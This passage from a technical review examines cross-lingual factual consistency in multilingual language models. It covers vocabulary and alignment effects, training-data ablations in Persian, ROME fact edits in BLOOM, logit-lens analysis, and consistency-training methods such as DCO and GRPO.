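*Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* found a small effect in the opposite direction. It compared XLM-V, which has 901,629 subwords, with a version of XLM-RoBERTa that has 250,002. XLM-V was slightly more consistent in every group of languages, whether grouped by script, family or region. Consistency dropped in the last layers of XLM-RoBERTa but rose in those of XLM-V. The paper suggests that XLM-V relies less on shared spelling and more on meaning. The gain does not seem to come from splitting names into fewer subwords, because the change in a name's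 length in subwords was almost unrelated to the change in consistency (a correlation of 0.06).

This comparison makes it unlikely that a larger vocabulary greatly reduces consistency, at least in this kind of model. It cannot show that a larger vocabulary improves consistency, because XLM-V also has many more parameters (each subword needs its own vector) and its developers trained it separately.

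In the experiment with two copies of English, sharing half of each vector instead of a fifth raised the transfer score from 8.6% to 82.7% with the same number of subwords. This suggests that sharing is a better thing to measure than the number of subwords. A larger vocabulary might lower consistency if it gives each language its own subwords for the same name, but it might have little effect if the languages still share them. To test this, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on the same text, varying vocabulary size and sharing independently.

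### Word alignment, code-switching and instruction tuning

A model can also learn which words correspond across languages without relying on shared subwords. *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* compared XLM-RoBERTa with two related models, one trained to match words with their translations (word alignment) and the other trained on code-switched text, in which names from one language replace their equivalents in another. Both were considerably more consistent than XLM-RoBERTa, especially for languages in non-Latin scripts. Word alignment did the most to prevent the loss of consistency from the middle layers onward.

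Part of the gain from code-switching may come from the test, because its English sentences with foreign names closely resemble the code-switched training text. The model might improve less on questions written entirely in Arabic or Tamil. A fairer baseline would be XLM-RoBERTa given the same amount of extra training on ordinary text.

Instruction tuning, which is further training to follow instructions, had little effect on consistency. mT0, the instruction-tuned version of mT5, was slightly more consistent than mT5, but the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B was no more consistent than the original. The paper suggests that mT0 improved because its additional training included multilingual tasks.

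Gaber and colleagues obtained much worse results with similar methods. Replacing words with their translations during training gave a transfer score of 2.2% for English and Arabic, and training the model to represent matching passages similarly gave 2.5%. The scores have errors of a few points, so neither is clearly better than the 0.9% obtained without these methods.

The difference probably comes from what the two studies test. Matching names can help a model link two names for Paris, which appears often in its training data. An invented company is unlikely to appear in a translation dictionary, so the model gets no direct help in linking its English and Arabic names. This training may therefore improve consistency for well-known entities without making every new fact available in both languages.

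### Removing facts from Persian training text

A model's answers can also match across languages because its training text contains the fact in both. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, measured how much this contributes. They continued training an English model with 572 million parameters on about 60 billion subwords of Persian, which shares almost no vocabulary with English. They trained several versions, each with different sentences removed from the Persian text, and tested them on 500 facts with five possible answers each. The wrong answers were deliberately close to the right one, such as other cities in the region where a person was born.

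The last two columns below are calculated from the published accuracies and the share of facts each model got right in both languages:

| Persian training text | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in Persian | COverlap | COverlap if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 26% | 23% | 21% |
| Complete | 53% | 47% | 46% | 33% |
| Random sentences removed | 54% | 47% | 49% | 34% |
| Sentences with both subject and answer removed | 53% | 40% | 39% | 29% |
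| All sentences naming the subject removed | 52% | 32% | 32% | 25% |

Removing random sentences did not lower the scores, so the loss of text alone cannot explain the drop in the last two rows. COverlap is about 14 points above the value for independent answers with the complete Persian text, and about 8 points above it without the sentences that name the subject. Much of the excess overlap in the complete model therefore depends on what it learned from Persian text, not only on transfer from English.

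Some facts do seem to transfer from English to Persian. In Persian, the model that never saw the subjects' names in that language got 39.9% of the facts it knew in English right, and 24.4% of the others. Before any Persian training, the figures were 27.5% and 24.1%, so differences in difficulty explain little of the gap. But the Persian text may still have contained some of the information. For example, if a sentence naming Einstein was removed, the next one could still state where "he" died.

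How often a subject appeared in the English text strongly affected whether facts about it transferred to Persian. When a subject appeared fewer than 1,000 times, knowing the fact in English gave the model almost no advantage in Persian. For subjects that appeared between 100,000 and 10 million times, the model correctly recalled in Persian 46% to 51% of the facts it knew in English. This helps to explain why facts about Persian figures, who are rare in English text, transferred less often than facts about globally famous subjects (25.0% compared with 41.5%).

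Replacing the sentences that named a subject with neutral ones that also named it, instead of deleting them, lowered Persian accuracy further, from 32.4% to 28.0%. Seeing a name in Persian was therefore not enough for the model to connect it with what it had learned in English. Oji and colleagues suggest that the repeated neutral sentences may have given the model a shallow idea of the subject that was tied only to Persian, or that the repetition itself may have lowered accuracy.

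## Interventions on trained models: edited facts, entity names and further training

If RankC reflects how a model connects its languages, it should predict what happens when researchers change the model. Qi and colleagues tested this by writing false facts into BLOOM-3b in English and checking whether these spread to other languages. They used ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which treats an early layer of the model as a store of associations that a subject's name retrieves. ROME slightly changes that layer's weights so that, for example, the name Steve Jobs retrieves Microsoft instead of Apple.

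They chose two languages with a high RankC with English (Spanish and Vietnamese) and two with a low one (Hungarian and Greek). After each edit, they compared only the original answer and the false one, and rescaled the two scores to add up to 100%. For "Steve Jobs worked for __", the results were:

| Language | RankC with English | Microsoft's share before the edit | Microsoft's share after |
|---|---|---|---|
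| English | – | 5% | 81% |
| Spanish | 52 | 7% | 88% |
| Vietnamese | 49 | 1% | 76% |
| Hungarian | 26 | 5% | 19% |
| Greek | 24 | 1% | 9% |

The other five questions showed the same pattern. BLOOM-3b always ranked the false answer above the original in Spanish and Vietnamese, and always below it in Hungarian and Greek. Over all six questions, the false answer's average share after the edit was 76% in Spanish, 74% in Vietnamese, 31% in Hungarian and 18% in Greek. Qi and colleagues conclude that consistency also indicates how strongly a new fact in one language affects answers in another.

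There is little evidence for this. The six questions cover only four facts, because two of them reword others. The small number of languages is a bigger problem. If the edits had transferred to two of the four languages for reasons unrelated to RankC, there would still be a one-in-six chance that those two had the highest RankC.

Another possible explanation is that BLOOM supports Spanish and Vietnamese but not Hungarian or Greek, so the edits may have spread to the languages it had learned and not to those that barely appeared in its training data. Turkish would be a better test, because BLOOM does not support it, yet Turkish agrees well with Western European languages in BLOOM-3b.

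### What the edits changed

The unscaled probabilities in Qi and colleagues' appendix support this alternative. Before the edit, BLOOM-3b gave the original answer, "Apple", a probability of 41% in English and 40% in Spanish, but only 0.8% in Greek and 0.008% in Hungarian. Rescaling hides this difference because "Apple" was still far more likely than "Microsoft" in all four languages.

Rescaled shares also hide changes when one answer is much more likely than the other. In Greek, Apple went from about 165 times as likely as Microsoft to about 10 times as likely, but Microsoft's share rose only from 1% to 9%. That is a 16-fold drop in the ratio, compared with about 100-fold in Spanish. The ratio fell more in Spanish and Vietnamese than in Hungarian or Greek on five of the six questions. On the sixth, the claim that Adobe created IBM Connections, it fell about 40-fold in both Spanish and Hungarian.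 The pattern therefore mostly holds, but the edits affected Hungarian and Greek more than the shares suggest.

The edits also seem to have removed the old facts more than they added new ones. In English, the probability of "Microsoft" fell from 2.2% to 0.6%, and "Microsoft" overtook "Apple" only because "Apple" fell to 0.14%. In five of the six questions, the false answer became less likely in English than before the edit. The effect that carried over to Spanish and Vietnamese was therefore mainly the loss of the original answer. A test that let the model answer freely would show whether it had adopted the false fact.

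Qi and colleagues chose names that consist of the same subwords in every language, so "Steve Jobs" appears in Latin letters even in the Greek question. Differences in spelling therefore can't explain why the edits spread to some languages and not others. But ROME ties its change to the subject's name, so an edit about Paris might spread even less to Greek, where the name is written differently.

### Translating the names in a fact

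RankC and vocabulary overlap each give one number for a pair of languages, so neither can be used to tell which facts a model will recall in both. Liu and colleagues tested a predictor for individual facts, which they call entity alignment and measure by asking the model to translate the names in each fact. The prompt gives three translated names as examples, then a fourth name to translate, such as the Japanese for "United Kingdom".

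They ran this test on the 12 models and 2,619 KLAR facts for which they also calculated COverlap. The alignment of two languages is the average of both directions:

alignment(l, l′) = ½ × (share of names translated correctly from l to l′ + share translated correctly from l′ to l)

They calculated alignment separately for subjects, for objects, and for facts in which the model translated both names correctly (joint alignment). Across the 136 language pairs, subject alignment and joint alignment each correlated with COverlap at more than 0.7 in every model. Object alignment correlated with it at more than 0.5.

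These correlations are not clearly stronger than those between vocabulary overlap and RankC in the 2023 models, although the models and consistency measures differ. They also have some of the same weaknesses. A model that is generally poor at Greek will translate Greek names and answer Greek questions badly. The object test also overlaps with the recall test, because both require the model to write the object's name correctly. This may be why COverlap almost never exceeded object alignment, except in OLMo 2 1B.

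The results for individual facts are more informative. Liu and colleagues count a fact as aligned for two languages if the model correctly translates the subject or the object in at least one direction. When a fact was not aligned, the model recalled it correctly in both languages less than 10% of the time. The last column of the table below, calculated from their counts, gives the largest possible share of failures that involved unaligned facts.

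| Model | Aligned facts | Facts correct in both languages | Failures without alignment, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 59% | 12% | 46% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 88% | 24% | 15% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 94% | 35% | 9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 98% | 52% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99% | 60% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% (rounded) | 64% | 1% |

A model that can't translate either name will therefore rarely recall the fact in both languages. But Gemma 3 12B passes the translation test for nearly every fact and still fails to recall 36% of them in both languages, so the test hardly helps predict which facts such a model will fail to recall. A stricter definition, requiring all four translations, would classify more facts as not aligned and might predict failures better. It still couldn't predict every failure, because some involve facts that the model doesn't know in any language.

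### Supplying the English name

Liu and colleagues also changed the prompts, which gives better evidence that recognizing the subject matters than a correlation does. In one version, they replaced the subject's name with its English equivalent. In the other, they kept the original name and added the English one in brackets, so a Japanese question about France contained both its Japanese and English names. In all 12 models, adding the English name worked better than replacing the original.

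The table shows the effect of adding the name. The last column gives the overlap adjusted for accuracy, as in the comparison of model sizes, from 0 (independent) to 1 (complete overlap).

| Model | Accuracy | COverlap | COverlap adjusted for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 27% → 31% | 27% → 28% | 0.14 → 0.12 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 43% → 56% | 39% → 55% | 0.16 → 0.26 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 51% → 58% | 51% → 60% | 0.26 → 0.32 |
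| Qwen3 8B | 65% → 69% | 67% → 73% | 0.36 → 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% → 76% | 74% → 82% | 0.42 → 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73% → 76% | 78% → 83% | 0.48 → 0.56 |

In every model in the table except the smallest OLMo, consistency rose by more than the higher accuracy would explain. OLMo 2 13B, which was trained mainly on English text, gained the most. It had evidently stored many facts that it could not retrieve when given a name in another language. Accuracy improved most in languages with non-Latin scripts, where the original names share the fewest subwords with English.

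The English names came from the dataset, so they were already matched to the right subjects. In practice, a chatbot would have to translate each name itself, and would probably make the most mistakes with obscure names, which are the ones it needs the most help with. Even with the English name supplied, of the facts that Gemma 3 12B recalls in at least one of two languages, it fails to recall about 17% in the other.

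### Correct answers lost in the last layers

A model can also identify the subject and retrieve the right answer but fail to output it in the language of the question. *Lost in Multilinguality* found signs of this in LLaMA 2 7B, which was trained mainly on English text, and BLOOM-560m. The paper used the logit lens, which turns the activations at an intermediate layer into a ranking of possible next subwords, as if that layer were the last.

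In LLaMA 2, the correct answer began to rise in the ranking around layer 12, both in English and in the language of the question. From layer 28, the English form dropped while the form in the question's language continued to rise. BLOOM showed the same two stages, starting around layers 15 and 19. The paper concludes that both models find the answer in a largely language-independent form and convert it to the target language only near the end.

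A comparison of activations supports the first part of this conclusion. In the middle layers, the same question produced similar activations in English and in other languages, even Arabic, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8. Part of that similarity could come from the type of question, so the paper also compared questions of the same type with different answers, such as the capitals of Canada and Spain. In LLaMA 2, the similarity between these questions began to drop at layer 12, while the similarity between versions of the same question in different languages stayed high until layer 28. The shared activations therefore seem to represent the answer as well as the type of question.

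The paper then looked at questions that the models answered correctly in English but not in another language. The correct answer again rose through the middle layers, but a wrong answer in the target language overtook it near the final layer. For example, when asked in Spanish for the capital of the Netherlands, LLaMA 2 answered "La Haya" (The Hague) instead of "Ámsterdam". In such cases, the correct answer in English often ranked first in the middle-to-upper layers.

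The rankings alone do not prove that the model had settled on the right answer. "Amsterdam" might rank high simply because it is closely associated with the Netherlands. The paper provides stronger evidence by replacing the model's final computations with a simple linear function:

final activations ≈ W × activations at layer n + b

It fitted W and b separately for each language, using 25 correctly answered facts from each of KLAR's 20 relations. The shortcut starts at layer 30 in LLaMA 2 and layer 21 in BLOOM, shortly after the change of language begins. The following table compares its average accuracy with that of other methods:

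| Method | LLaMA 2 7B | BLOOM-560m |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.5% | 43.2% |
| Linear shortcut | 76.1% | 51.7% |
| Further training on 25 facts per relation | 72.3% | 31.7% |
| Translating the question to English and the answer back | 53.9% | 28.0% |

The evaluation included the facts used to fit the shortcut, but the models had already answered those correctly, so the gain must have come from other facts. Where the shortcut corrected an answer, the information needed was present before the last layers, but the original computation did not use it.

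The net gain is about 16% of LLaMA 2's errors and 15% of BLOOM's. These figures don't measure how many errors arise in the last layers, since a linear function may repair only some of them and some repairs may have other causes. They do show that disagreement between languages doesn't always mean that the model stores the fact separately in each.

### Training for consistency and its effect on accuracy

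Researchers can also train a finished model to agree across languages. If RankC measures something useful, raising it should also improve the answers. One method for doing so is direct consistency optimization (DCO), which Liu, Qi and colleagues introduced in March 2026. It needs translated questions and candidate answers, but not the correct answers. In its simplest form, it trains the model towards this target:

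new probability of an answer in l ∝ old probability in l × old probability of its translation in l′

Suppose a model gives Apple 70% and Microsoft 30% in English, but Apple 40% and Microsoft 60% in Spanish. Multiplying each company's two probabilities gives 0.28 for Apple and 0.18 for Microsoft, which rescale to 61% and 39% in both languages. Apple ranks first because the model was more confident in English. Favoring the more confident language can raise accuracy if confident answers are more often right. Qwen2.5 14B was more confident, on average, on the MMMLU exam questions it answered correctly.

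Liu, Qi and colleagues trained nine models to align English with one other language at a time. On BMLAMA, RankC rose by 12 to 17 points and accuracy in languages other than English by 12 to 18 points. Higher accuracy accounts for much of the gain in consistency. For Qwen2.5 14B, it accounts for 8 to 10 points of the 15.4-point rise in RankC, according to the same rough calculation used for the BLOOM models of different sizes. The rest probably comes partly from more shared mistakes and more similar rankings of the other candidates.

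The method can also make two languages agree by damaging the better one. Liu, Qi and colleagues varied how strongly each language influenced the other in a test with English and Swahili, again on MMMLU:

| Training | RankC | Change in English accuracy, in points | Change in Swahili accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4 | – | – |
| Equal influence | 59.2 | −4.8 | +2.3 |
| English mainly follows Swahili | 59.5 | −11.7 | +0.2 |
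| Swahili mainly follows English | 56.6 | Stable | +4.2 |

The setting with the highest RankC was the worst for users, and the one with the lowest RankC after training was the best. Choosing the setting by RankC alone would lower accuracy in English by almost 12 points and barely improve it in Swahili.

In September 2026, Qi, Wang and colleagues published a broader comparison of DCO, INCLINE, EN-Align and CALM. EN-Align trains the model to prefer its English answer in other languages, while CALM trains it to prefer the most common answer across languages. The researchers tested the methods on Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 4B and Aya Expanse 8B, using BMLAMA, MMMLU and XCSQA, both with pairs of languages and, where the method allowed it, with all languages together.

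Counting the results in their main table shows when RankC and accuracy moved together:

| Test | What the model ranks | Same direction | RankC up, accuracy down | No change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMLAMA | Names | 18 of 18 | 0 | 0 |
| MMMLU and XCSQA | Option letters | 21 of 36 | 13 | 2 |

Only some of the 13 conflicting results are too small to matter. When Gemma was trained on pairs of languages, EN-Align raised its RankC on MMMLU by 5.3 points but lowered its accuracy by 3.8. A tendency to choose the same option letter could explain some of these conflicts. When the candidate answers are names, they change from question to question, so this tendency is less likely to raise the score.

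DCO was the most reliable method in this comparison. It raised RankC on every test with every model, and its largest drop in accuracy was 0.4 points.

### Whether the gains carry over to other questions

If a model's RankC and accuracy rise on one test, it may have connected its languages better, or it may only have adapted to that kind of test. *PolyFact* provides evidence for the second explanation. It trained OLMo 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on multiple-choice questions from its own dataset of 58,807 Wikidata facts in 12 languages. DCO raised RankC by 5.9 points in both models on new questions from this dataset, but by only 0.2 and 0.5 points on BMLAMA, a fairly similar test that also covers simple facts and provides a list of candidates.

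Qi, Wang and colleagues likewise found that gains carried over poorly between datasets unless the answers had the same format. This fits an earlier result by Liu, Qi and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5 14B on MMMLU's microeconomics questions and raised its RankC by about 11 points on other MMMLU subjects, where the model also chose among four letters.

Free-text answers are a harder test, because the model has to produce the name without a list. *PolyFact* used KLAR for this and compared four methods:

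- Supervised training teaches the model the correct answer in each language separately.
- DCO matches the probabilities of candidates across languages.
- CM-Align, like EN-Align, uses the model's English answers as a guide.
- A version of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, has the model write answers in all 12 languages and rewards correct ones, with a bonus if all 12 are correct.

The table gives the changes in percentage points. Free-text accuracy is for the KLAR languages that were also in the training data.

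| Method | OLMo: RankC | OLMo: free-text accuracy | Qwen: RankC | Qwen: free-text accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | −0.6 | +1.3 | +3.3 | +2.8 |
| DCO | +5.9 | +6.3 | +5.9 | −0.6 |
| CM-Align | +1.6 | +11.8 | +1.1 | +5.6 |
| GRPO | −0.1 | +8.4 | +1.6 | +9.4 |

DCO improved RankC most in both models. In Qwen, that gain did not carry over to free text. In OLMo, DCO also raised free-text accuracy, but CM-Align and GRPO raised it more, with little or no gain in RankC. Gains in RankC on multiple-choice questions therefore poorly predicted which method would produce more correct free-text answers.

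*PolyFact* reports accuracy on KLAR, not agreement across languages, so this result does not quite show that DCO failed to make free-text answers consistent. DCO might have made more of Qwen's wrong answers match. Comparing the answers across languages would show whether it did.

If models often fail while writing the answer, that would help explain the difference between the methods. DCO changes how the model ranks answers it is given, while GRPO trains it to write them. In one Spanish example, the original OLMo ranked "London" high in its later layers but ranked "Londres", the form it needed, much lower. After GRPO training, "Londres" ranked above "London". *PolyFact* shows this for only two examples, one in Spanish and one in Chinese, which illustrate the explanation but are too few to test it.

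GRPO also improved OLMo's free-text accuracy by an average of 5.9 points in ten languages that were not in the training data. Catalan, Dutch and Vietnamese gained 11 to 13 points each, while Greek lost 2.1 and Hebrew 0.4. The three languages with the large gains use the Latin alphabet, which suggests that script still affects how much such training helps languages it did not include.

*PolyFact* also found that RankC and free-text accuracy can move in opposite directions. Before applying any of the four methods, it trained versions of both models on translated talks containing 235.5 million subwords. In OLMo, this raised RankC by 1.3 points on the *PolyFact* questions and 1.5 on BMLAMA but lowered free-text accuracy by 7.5 points. The paper attributes the loss to disrupted text generation rather than lost knowledge, because accuracy hardly changed when the model was given a list of candidate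 answers.

Liu, Qi and colleagues report a more favourable result for written answers, but from a small test. They trained Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B on English and Chinese questions, using a reinforcement learning method with the same aim as DCO. The models could reason in writing before answering. On MMMLU, COverlap rose from 68.9% to 72.3% for Qwen and from 70.9% to 71.8% for Gemma. Adjusted for accuracy in each language, the score rose from 0.54 to 0.66 for Qwen but fell from 0.50 to 0.48 for Gemma. The models still chose from four options, so the test does not show whether they would name the same person or place without a list.
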